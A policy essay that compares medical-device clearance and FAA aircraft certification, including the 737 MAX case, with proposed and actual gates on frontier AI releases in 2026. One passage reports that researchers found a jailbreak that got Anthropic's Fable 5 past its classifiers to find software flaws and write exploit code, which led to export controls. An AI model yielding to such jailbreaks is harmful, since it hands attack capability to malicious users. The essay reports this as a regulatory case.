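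A new mesh typically cited a single predicate, which had been on the market for about four and a half years. That predicate usually had predicates of its own, so the median mesh had 33 ancestors, and the chains averaged seven generations. Of the 74 meshes with usable records, 52 traced back to products sold before 1976, when manufacturers did not have to prove that a device was safe or worked. The chains for the other 22 ended at missing records. One old product, Mersilene Mesh, had 183 descendants.

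The older meshes in these chains supplied very little evidence for the newer ones. Zargar and Carr examined the public records of the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants and found no clinical data for any of them. The records for three of the meshes mentioned laboratory tests but gave no results. The FDA may have seen more than it published, but doctors and patients could not check.

Manufacturers had recalled three of the ancestors because flaws in their design or materials caused serious injuries. By then each had been on the market for three to five years, long enough for other companies to cite it as a predicate. Twelve of the 74 new meshes, or 16%, descended from at least one of the three. The new meshes did not necessarily have the same flaws, and Zargar and Carr could not measure how often flaws passed from one device to the next. The FDA's public summaries made inherited flaws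 hard to spot because they listed only a device's immediate predicates. In 2014, after reports of injuries had risen sharply, the agency moved to put mesh for pelvic organ prolapse into class III.

A company can also combine features that the FDA has accepted separately. DePuy's ASR XL was an artificial hip in which a metal ball moved in a metal socket. Lefkovich and Rothenberg summarise research by Ardaugh and colleagues, who found that DePuy had compared different features of the hip with different predicates. No single predicate had all of the features, and the FDA cleared the hip without a clinical trial.

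The metal surfaces wore against each other and shed particles into the body. In 2007, an Australian registry reported that an unusual number of patients with ASR hips needed repeat surgery (*Framing the failure of medical implants*). DePuy recalled the hips in August 2010 (*Predictive factors affecting long-term survivorship of ASR metal-on-metal total hip arthroplasty*). By September 2016, surgeons at one Finnish hospital had reoperated on 316 of 887 patients who had received the ASR XL or a related version that resurfaced the patient's own joint (*Host-specific factors affect the pathogenesis of adverse reaction to metal debris*).

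Combining old parts can also produce something useful. Lefkovich and Rothenberg traced the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot, to a network of 50 devices in 15 product categories, including operating tables and gauze. They think the FDA probably asked for extra tests of the original robot. If so, the reviewers recognised that they could not tell what the machine could do from a list of familiar parts.

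### The case for the short route

The FDA argues in *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* that most of the device types it clears have long records of use without safety concerns. Full review of all of them would add cost, delay patients' access and take reviewers away from riskier products. If every device cleared in 2025 had needed premarket approval, the FDA would have had to approve about 80 times as many devices by that route. Companies would also have had to pay for thousands of trials, many to test small changes to familiar products. For example, a full trial of a powered wheelchair with a new battery would probably reveal little that a laboratory test could not.

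The FDA can also stop a type of device from using the 510(k) route if it proves dangerous. Since 1976 it has barred 1,758 devices from use as predicates, 1,477 of them since 2012. The average 510(k) application has more than doubled in length since 2009, to over 1,000 pages. In any given year, fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices are recalled under the FDA's two most serious categories.

The recall figure is only partly reassuring, because a small annual rate adds up over the years a device is in use, and companies recall devices only for problems someone has noticed. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, concluded that the 510(k) route did not thoroughly evaluate devices for safety and effectiveness. The FDA and the Institute could both be right, because a device that causes no obvious harm may still not help patients much.

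### What companies test when the gate asks for little

AI-enabled medical devices give some idea of how much evidence companies produce under these rules. Most of these devices are software that helps doctors read scans. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, a review by Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (*PLOS Digital Health*, August 2026), covers every AI-enabled device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025, as listed by the agency and the American College of Radiology.

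The reviewers searched the FDA's public summaries of the devices for links to registered trials, and searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for publications. They recorded the outcomes each trial was designed to measure. They counted an outcome as patient-centred if it reflected survival, serious illness, quality of life or the ability to function, but not if it reflected diagnostic accuracy.

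Of the 1,357 devices, 34 (2.5%) were linked to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Only 12 had posted results, and 3 (0.2%) had been through a trial whose main measure was a patient-centred outcome. The figure of 34 is an overcount, because the reviewers' own table classes 4 of the trials as retrospective. Of the 34 trials, 25 had 500 participants or fewer. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only 3 of the trials.

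Companies may have tested the other devices in ways the review didn't capture. The review could have missed trials where the FDA's summary was unavailable or contained no link. It did not search systematically for unregistered studies, and it had no access to tests that manufacturers kept private. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 68.6% of the devices it covered had been tested on existing patient data, while 22.8% had no reported clinical testing. A test on stored scans can show whether software finds a fracture, but not whether patients recover better when their doctors use it.

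The review also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so it can't show that AI devices have weaker evidence than others. The route to market may explain much of the shortage of evidence. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 691 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 2023. Of these, 96.7% came through 510(k) clearance, and randomised trials were reported for only 6.

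Abulibdeh and colleagues blame commercial incentives as well as the rules. Investors reward a company for getting clearance, and insurers may then pay for the device even if no one has shown that it helps patients. A long trial brings little immediate return, and the company may have replaced the software by the time the trial ends. Companies can't sell a device until the FDA clears it, but for most AI devices the FDA doesn't require the kind of trials that drug companies must finish before sale.

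The reviewers propose tests on varied patient data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and an outcome trial of at least 2,000 afterwards. The outcome trial would be the most informative and the hardest to enforce, because drug companies have often failed to finish studies they promised to do after approval.

### What would count as an equivalent AI model?

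With a tiered system, an AI regulator could avoid fully reviewing every chatbot and coding tool. Device law also has a useful default, which is to put a new type of device in the highest class until the company justifies moving it down. An AI law could treat models with new capabilities the same way. The Ada Lovelace Institute considers foundation models at least as complex as class III devices, and more novel. It also suggests lighter requirements for small companies with few users. But device classes depend on the product, so a pacemaker is in class III even if a small company makes it. A small AI company could also build a dangerous model.

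Deciding when two AI models are equivalent is the harder problem. The first part of the device test is whether two products have the same intended use, which does little to establish equivalence between models that people use for almost anything. The second part compares their technology, but two models with the same basic design can have very different capabilities if one was trained much more. A regulator would need to compare measured capabilities and safeguards as well as designs.

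Some models could pass such a comparison. For example, a developer might fix a fault in an approved model, or train a smaller one to imitate it. If tests showed that the new version could do nothing more dangerous than the original and that its safeguards still worked, a short review would make sense.

Similarity to an earlier model is much weaker evidence of safety when the new model is more capable. The earlier model may have been safe because it lacked the ability to do serious harm. If it could not find unknown flaws in well-protected software, it posed little danger of that kind even when its safeguards failed. A successor with that ability, such as OpenAI's Astra, depends on safeguards that its predecessor never needed, and the predecessor's good record can't show that they will work. In the terms of the device test, the new ability raises a different question of safety.

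Small increases in capability could still add up over several releases, and AI developers release new models much faster than manufacturers release new surgical meshes. A regulator could limit this by comparing each model with the last one that passed a full review, rather than with the previous release. It could also recheck every model that relied on a comparison with one that later proved unsafe.

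An AI law would also need a rule for models already on the market when it took effect. After 1976, some high-risk types of device already on sale could use the 510(k) route until the FDA either moved them to a lower class or required premarket approval. This was meant to be temporary, but FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification* dates the start of the programme to complete those decisions to 2009. An AI law that accepted existing models as a basis for comparison would risk the same delay, unless the regulator tested those models first.

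## How can an aircraft fly before its design is certified?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, lets a manufacturer fly an uncertified design for certain purposes, away from crowds and without paying passengers. Aviation law controls where a test takes place as well as who takes part because a prototype aircraft, unlike a trial drug, can crash into a town. An airline cannot sell tickets on that aircraft until the FAA has approved both the design and the individual plane.

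### Separate permissions for design, factory and aircraft

Part 21 of the federal aviation regulations treats a design, the factory that builds it and each finished aircraft as separate things to approve.

| Certificate | What it covers | What the FAA must find |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design | The design meets the safety rules that apply to it |
| Production certificate | The factory | The manufacturer can keep building aircraft that match the approved design |
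| Standard airworthiness certificate | One aircraft | This aircraft matches the approved design and is in a condition for safe flight |
| Experimental certificate | One aircraft, for a stated purpose | The aircraft will serve a permitted purpose, within limits that protect the public |

The separate approvals catch different faults. A factory can leave a bolt out of a well-designed aircraft, or build a dangerous design perfectly.

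The approval requirement also applies at a slightly different point for aircraft than for drugs. *Understanding Experimental Aircraft Limitations* (Reigel, 2025) quotes the federal statute, which bars anyone from operating a civil aircraft in air commerce without an airworthiness certificate. The ban covers flying rather than selling, so manufacturers can sign contracts years before certification. Southwest Airlines ordered Boeing's 737 MAX 7 in 2013 but couldn't fly passengers on it until the FAA approved the design in August 2026.

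"Air commerce" includes any flight that might endanger other air traffic, so even a test flight needs a certificate of some kind. A manufacturer can run simulations, wind tunnel tests and engine tests on the ground without one. It therefore needs permission from roughly the point where its research could hurt strangers.

### From an agreed set of rules to an approved design

A certification project begins with the FAA and the manufacturer settling the *certification basis*, the exact set of requirements that the design must meet (FAA, *How it Works*, 2026). They start from the rules in force when the manufacturer applied. If the design has a new feature that those rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The agency can also grant an exemption, or accept a different safety measure that protects people equally well.

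Certification is harder when the whole aircraft is new. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a bill in Congress meant to improve type certification for new kinds of aircraft, such as electric air taxis, including those that have no standards yet. An AI regulator would also start without standards for almost every model.

The manufacturer then writes certification plans, proposing a test, analysis, inspection or simulation to show compliance with each rule. The FAA decides what result would be good enough. As with a drug trial, the two sides can agree on this before the company pays for most of the work.

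Next the company builds prototypes, and the FAA inspects them against the drawings, because testing an aircraft that differs from the design proves little. The company's pilots fly first. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the company must meet the structural rules, finish its ground tests and give the FAA a signed report of its own test flights before the official flight tests begin. FAA pilots can then fly the aircraft. If the design passes, the FAA issues the type certificate. It then issues the production certificate once it is satisfied with the factory's quality controls.

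The FAA says a new aircraft type takes five to nine years to certify, and an amended certificate for a changed version of an existing type usually takes three to five. Under the federal rule reproduced on CustomsMobile, an application for a large airliner expires after five years and most others after three, unless the FAA agrees at the outset that the product needs longer. A company that runs out of time may have to meet newer safety rules.

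### What an experimental certificate allows

Most flying before a design is certified takes place under an experimental certificate. The July 2026 text of eCFR's *Airworthiness Certificates* lists the permitted purposes, which include research and development, flights to show compliance with the rules, training the applicant's crews, and market surveys. Amateur aircraft builders and air racers also use this certificate.

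To get an experimental airworthiness certificate for research, a company tells the FAA the purpose of the experiment, how many flights it expects to make or how long it expects the experiment to take, and where the aircraft will fly. The FAA inspects the aircraft and can ask for any information it needs to safeguard the general public. The company doesn't have to show that the design meets the safety rules, because the flights may be needed to find out whether it does.

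Market surveys are a surprising item on the list, because drug and device law forbid test marketing. An aircraft manufacturer may demonstrate an uncertified aircraft to customers and train their crews in it. The aircraft needs a maintenance programme and must normally have flown for at least 50 hours, or 5 if it is a modified version of a certified type. Aviation law can be more relaxed here because a sales demonstration puts few people on board, far fewer than Merrell reached with thalidomide.

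The operating limits do most of the work of protecting the public. Under the rules on eCFR, a pilot may test an aircraft only over open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic. Someone who flies under an experimental certificate must also:

- use the aircraft only for the purpose on the certificate;
- stay within an area that the FAA assigns until flights have shown that the aircraft is controllable and has no hazardous characteristics;
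- keep away from densely populated areas and congested airways unless the FAA has authorised the flight;
- fly by day and in clear conditions unless the FAA allows otherwise;
- tell air traffic control, and everyone on board, that the aircraft is experimental.

An aircraft flying before its design is certified generally may not carry people or cargo for pay in operations that require an airline's or commercial operator's certificate. There are narrow exceptions for flight training and for flights that support space vehicles.

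The FAA recently relaxed some of these conditions. PolicyRisk's *FAA Modernizes Rules for Light-Sport and Experimental Aircraft* reports that experimental certificates for research, compliance flights, crew training and market surveys now last three years instead of one. FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification* (2025), the rule behind the change, explains the agency's general principle, the "safety continuum", that certification must be more rigorous the more an aircraft's operation exposes the public to risk.

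Test flights can still kill the crew. In April 2011 a Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed at Roswell, New Mexico, during a one-engine-out take-off test, killing both pilots and both engineers. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, found that Gulfstream had set the take-off speeds too low and had not properly investigated two earlier flights in which the aircraft rolled unexpectedly. The research permission did not prevent those mistakes, but nobody outside the aircraft was hurt. The FAA certified the jet in 2012, after Gulfstream corrected the speeds.

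Because these rules protect outsiders, they offer a better model for risky AI experiments than drug trials do. An AI regulator could similarly specify which networks a model may reach during a test, and loosen the limits as the developer showed in earlier tests that it could control the model. An AI agent would be harder to contain, though, because once on the internet it can reach a computer anywhere, while an aircraft over the desert can fly only as far as its fuel allows.

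### Why nobody can test for one failure in a billion hours

A catastrophic failure is one likely to kill many people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. FAA rules for large airliners require any such failure to be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance interprets as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour.

Regulators used past accidents to derive the limit of one occurrence per billion flight hours for each type of catastrophic failure. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft system failures had caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators then assumed an aircraft might have about 100 possible catastrophic failures. To keep the total at one per 10 million hours, each could happen only once in a billion hours. The figure of 100 was a convenient guess, so the limit is less precise than it looks.

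No test programme could show that an aircraft's failure rate is below one in a billion per flight hour. If a failure occurs at a constant rate *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is *e*<sup>−*rT*</sup>. For this chance to fall to 5%, *rT* must be about 3. A manufacturer that wanted 95% confidence in a rate that low would therefore need about 3 billion hours without a failure. Ten aircraft flying around the clock would take more than 34,000 years.

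Certification rules require at least 300 hours of reliability flying for an aircraft with a new type of turbine engine, and 150 hours for other aircraft. By the same calculation, 300 hours without a particular failure would show only that the failure probably happens less than once in 100 hours. The target rate is 10 million times lower than that.

Engineers analyze an aircraft's safety by listing everything its systems do, asking how each function could fail, and classifying the consequences from minor to catastrophic. For each catastrophic outcome, they work out which combinations of smaller failures could cause it. Suppose an aircraft needs at least one of two hydraulic pumps, and each pump fails about once in 100,000 hours, a rate that a laboratory can measure. If the pumps fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

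The calculation assumes that the pumps fail independently. If a shared power supply, a maintenance error or a single fire could disable both, the true risk is far higher. Engineers therefore look for common causes of failure, and the rules forbid any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure seems.

Software is harder to fit into this method because it doesn't wear out. Every copy of a program contains the same errors, and the same conditions trigger them, so two computers running the same program may fail together. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, researchers at NASA, argued in 1993 that no practical amount of testing could establish that software meets a target like one in a billion. They also warned against assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

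Regulators rely on *software assurance*, evidence about how carefully a company wrote and checked its code. The usual standard, DO-178C, has 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and fewer for software whose failure would do less harm. Developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. The tests must exercise every decision in the code, and someone other than the author must verify much of the work. These steps don't produce a failure rate. A neural network would be difficult to certify this way because its developer can't trace a requirement to particular weights.

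The method also depends on engineers classifying failures correctly. If they decide that a fault is not catastrophic, the strictest requirements no longer apply to it, as happened with the 737 MAX.

### Company employees who act for the regulator

The FAA's certification service has more than 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other staff, who oversee nearly all civil aircraft, engines and propellers in the United States. They can't check every drawing, so the FAA delegates some of the work to qualified people outside the agency. Federal law allows this, and the practice dates from the 1920s. Under an *Organization Designation Authorization* (ODA), a group of a manufacturer's employees reviews documents, approves test results or issues certificates on the FAA's behalf.

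The FAA says delegation does not let companies certify themselves, because it supervises the work and stays involved in testing new technology. It argues that delegation multiplies the expertise available for safety checks and that American aviation could hardly have succeeded without it. Company staff with delegated authority may issue an ordinary airworthiness certificate after inspecting an aircraft, but they need the FAA's written approval before issuing an experimental one.

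The manufacturer pays these employees and can promote or dismiss them, so it could put pressure on them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did this work said they had felt undue pressure. Investigators for the US House of Representatives' transportation committee later published the figure. A 2022 FAA policy requires companies to investigate every allegation of interference and report the result to the agency. It also gives the employees a direct way to speak to FAA officials.

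AI developers would be in a similar position if a regulator lacked the staff or computers to test their models. Delegation could give the regulator access to the people who know a model best, but those people may also have shares in the company and a launch date to meet.

### How the 737 MAX passed

Boeing announced the 737 MAX in 2011, after its European rival Airbus had begun selling a version of the A320 with more efficient engines. Redesigning the 737 was faster than developing a new aircraft and would spare airlines much of the cost of retraining pilots. Boeing promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training.

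The new engines were larger, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wing. In some steep manoeuvres, this made the nose rise more easily than on the older 737. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

Boeing originally intended MCAS for a rare situation at high speed. It acted only if the aircraft was pointing too steeply into the oncoming air and pulling a strong g-force, and it could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test pilots noticed a similar handling problem at low speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to cover them. Engineers removed the g-force condition and let the software move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. It could also act again after a pilot corrected it. MCAS now depended on a single sensor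 measuring the angle of the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two.

Boeing had not classified an MCAS malfunction as catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds, using an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the outcome catastrophic. The House committee found that Boeing did not share this test result with the FAA.

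The FAA had tested MCAS in flight, and its test pilots knew about the extension to low speeds. But the Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not know. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing. The officials who agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual still thought the system operated only in rare conditions. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, about five years after Boeing applied.

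On 29 October 2018 a nearly new MAX operated by Indonesia's Lion Air took off from Jakarta with a faulty sensor. MCAS forced the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators also blamed poor maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency. The FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In an analysis that December, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime.

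On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. This crew knew about the procedure and switched off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel enough to recover. When they switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets*.

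China grounded the aircraft the next day. The FAA, whose certificate many other countries had relied on, grounded it on 13 March and kept it grounded for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, to act only once each time they detected a steep angle, and to leave pilots enough control to overcome it. Pilots also had to train in a simulator. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, in a deal that deferred a criminal charge. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

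Official reviews disagreed about how much of the system had failed. In January 2020 the Special Committee to Review the Federal Aviation Administration's Aircraft Certification Process (2020), appointed by the transportation secretary, concluded that certification and delegation were broadly effective and should be improved rather than replaced. The House committee blamed Boeing's concealment and the FAA's "grossly insufficient" oversight. The crashes support the House committee's view on the narrower question of MCAS. The FAA could legally have refused the design, but the people who needed to understand its most dangerous feature did not have the facts. An AI regulator with a strong veto could make the same mistake if a developer changed a model late in the review, or told one team about a change but not another.

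### What changed after the crashes

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating decisions on critical design features. The FAA also approves the individual employees of manufacturers who act on its behalf, and the law penalises managers who interfere with them.

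The Act also ordered an outside review of Boeing's safety culture. The 24-member panel reported in February 2024 and made 53 recommendations to Boeing and the FAA. It found that many Boeing employees did not share senior managers' view of how well the company handled safety.

In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in mid-air. Nobody died. The NTSB found that workers had removed the panel at the factory and failed to replace four bolts, so the failure was in production, not design. Delegation to Boeing can't fully explain it, because the FAA had taken back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, and this aircraft left the factory in 2023. A government inspector doing the final check can overlook missing bolts behind a finished wall as easily as a company inspector can.

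After the accident, the FAA limited production of the MAX to 38 aircraft a month. According to Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, the limit had risen to 47 by summer 2026. The agency had also taken over issuing airworthiness certificates for Boeing's 787 in 2022 because of production quality problems. Boeing kept its wider authority to do other certification work, which the FAA renewed for three years in May 2025.

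The FAA let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates in two steps. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them on alternating weeks for some MAX and 787 aircraft (FAA, 2025). The FAA compared eight months of results, found similar production quality in both sets of checks, and let Boeing issue the certificates for all aircraft of both types from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026). It says its inspectors can now spend more time looking for faults earlier in production.

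Alternating weeks was a sensible test because the FAA and Boeing's staff were checking aircraft from the same factories. But Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing their work with its own, so they may have been more careful than usual. The results also cover only whether finished aircraft match an approved design, not whether Boeing's employees would now challenge an unsafe design such as the original MCAS.

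Design reviews have become slower, and the FAA is more directly involved in them. The FAA approved the smaller MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, after almost ten years of work. The FAA (2026) says that it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and pilots' likely reactions, instead of leaving it all to Boeing. It required changes to the flight-control software, the system that alerts pilots to problems, and an engine anti-ice system that could overheat and weaken the surrounding structure. Some of the delay came from that redesign, so closer supervision does not explain all of it. Boeing could test the aircraft and build others throughout, but airlines could not carry passengers on them.

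### Aircraft that need no civil certificate

The ban that Reigel quotes applies to "civil aircraft". Federal law puts most aircraft that governments operate for their own purposes, such as fighting wars or forest fires, in a separate category called *public aircraft*. These don't need an FAA type or airworthiness certificate, though they generally have to follow air traffic rules in shared airspace. The exemption usually doesn't cover commercial flights, such as those carrying paying passengers.

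The armed forces run their own safety reviews and may decide for themselves to accept more risk in return for military advantage. The V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, entered service with the US Marines in 2007. The AW609, a smaller civil aircraft of the same kind, first flew in 2003 and still had no FAA certificate in 2025. Osprey crashes have killed more than 60 people, about half of them before the aircraft entered service. Military flying is more dangerous than civil flying anyway, so these deaths don't prove that civil certification would have saved lives.

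Commercial aircraft need civil certification, but aircraft used by the state are exempt. An AI law with the same exemption would let a developer supply an unapproved model to the armed forces or an intelligence agency while waiting for permission to sell it to the public.

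## What gates on AI release exist or have been proposed?

No law in the United States or the European Union requires an AI developer to get an authority's approval before releasing a general-purpose model. Some US states require developers to publish or report information, and the European Commission can restrict a model that is already on the market. In the summer of 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to delay a third. The government acted without a law written for the purpose, and the White House maintained that nobody needed its permission to release a model.

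China has come closer to a formal gate with its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023. A company that wants to offer the Chinese public a service that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The measures don't apply to organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they separate research from release much as drug law does. But the assessment mostly tests whether a model produces content the state forbids.

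### What American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), they must publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

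None of these laws lets a state official refuse a release. An auditor in Illinois may report serious problems, but the developer won't need a favorable report to launch its next model.

The disclosure laws could still help a later regulator. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says his company supported them before it supported a gate because disclosure would produce the evidence for a better law. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the worst risks would take or how to test for them, so a binding law might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for the government to have the power to block a model.

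### Europe's power to act after launch

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers who place general-purpose models on the European market. A model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to carry "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, but doesn't need the Commission's approval before launch.

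The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

The Commission can therefore reject a product only after the developer has released it. Unlike the FDA, it has to find a problem with a product people are already using. Because the duties begin when a product goes on the market and the Act exempts much research, lawyers also disagree about how far the Act applies to models still in testing.

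### The American order of 2 June 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI on 2 June. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had postponed a nearly identical order in late May after inviting AI executives to the signing. The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, would decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

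Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask the government whether a model was covered, then give officials access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the two sides would choose together. The 30 days would come before this first limited release, which may be well before the public one. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

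The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI. On paper, it sets up voluntary notification. But it leaves intact any authority agencies already had under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those laws against Anthropic.

### Fable and Mythos go offline

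On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who would use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 went to the general public, with smaller AI systems called classifiers that blocked requests that might help an attacker. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test these safeguards before the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the US government had also approved the launch (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

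At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get an export licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time.

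The order covered research as well as sale. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Drug law lets a company study a drug it may not sell, but some of Anthropic's staff could no longer legally work with their company's newest model. Export law restricts who may receive a technology and makes no general allowance for people trying to make it safer.

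In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Officials acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models and builds its own. The researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They had used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

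Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known. When it later ran the same tasks on other models, its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the attack code. If those results are right, the order couldn't have kept this ability from a Chinese intelligence agency. But Anthropic was judging the evidence against its own product, and officials might reasonably have worried that one way past the safeguards would lead to a more serious one.

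More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. In a letter on 26 June, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of organisations. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The letter also allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

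By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also refuses harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to help with the tests, and computing power for the government's research. The Commerce Department reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed (Cyber Security News, 2026).

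### OpenAI waits for GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Officials hoped that seeing such models early would help them identify threats ranging from cyberattacks to military misuse, according to Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6*.

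OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. It described the arrangement as temporary and said a staggered release was not its preferred method. Its executives couldn't share details of how the White House was approving customers, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models, ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions.

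On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, and the company announced a public launch for 9 July. A White House official disputed the source's account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

That was probably legally accurate, since OpenAI had received a request rather than an order. But Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later described the pressure behind such requests when a lawmaker asked him at a congressional hearing whether the government could make the next company come forward (S&P Global, 2026). He answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the June order. A company had good reason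 to agree to a request after just seeing a rival lose its main product on 90 minutes' notice.

### A licence with no published standard

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, argues in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) that the administration had created a licensing system in disguise. He opposes an FDA for AI but thinks this system was worse in some ways, because a regulator set up by Congress would have to decide on technical grounds, publish its reasons and hear appeals. Anthropic instead had to negotiate in private, and nobody outside the talks knew what had made Fable 5 too dangerous or what would make it safe enough.

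The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce had sent an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that one company now needs a licence. American export law treats giving a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but people who use Fable 5 send questions and receive answers without seeing the weights or the code. Commerce decided in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as releasing a technology, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service rather than an export.

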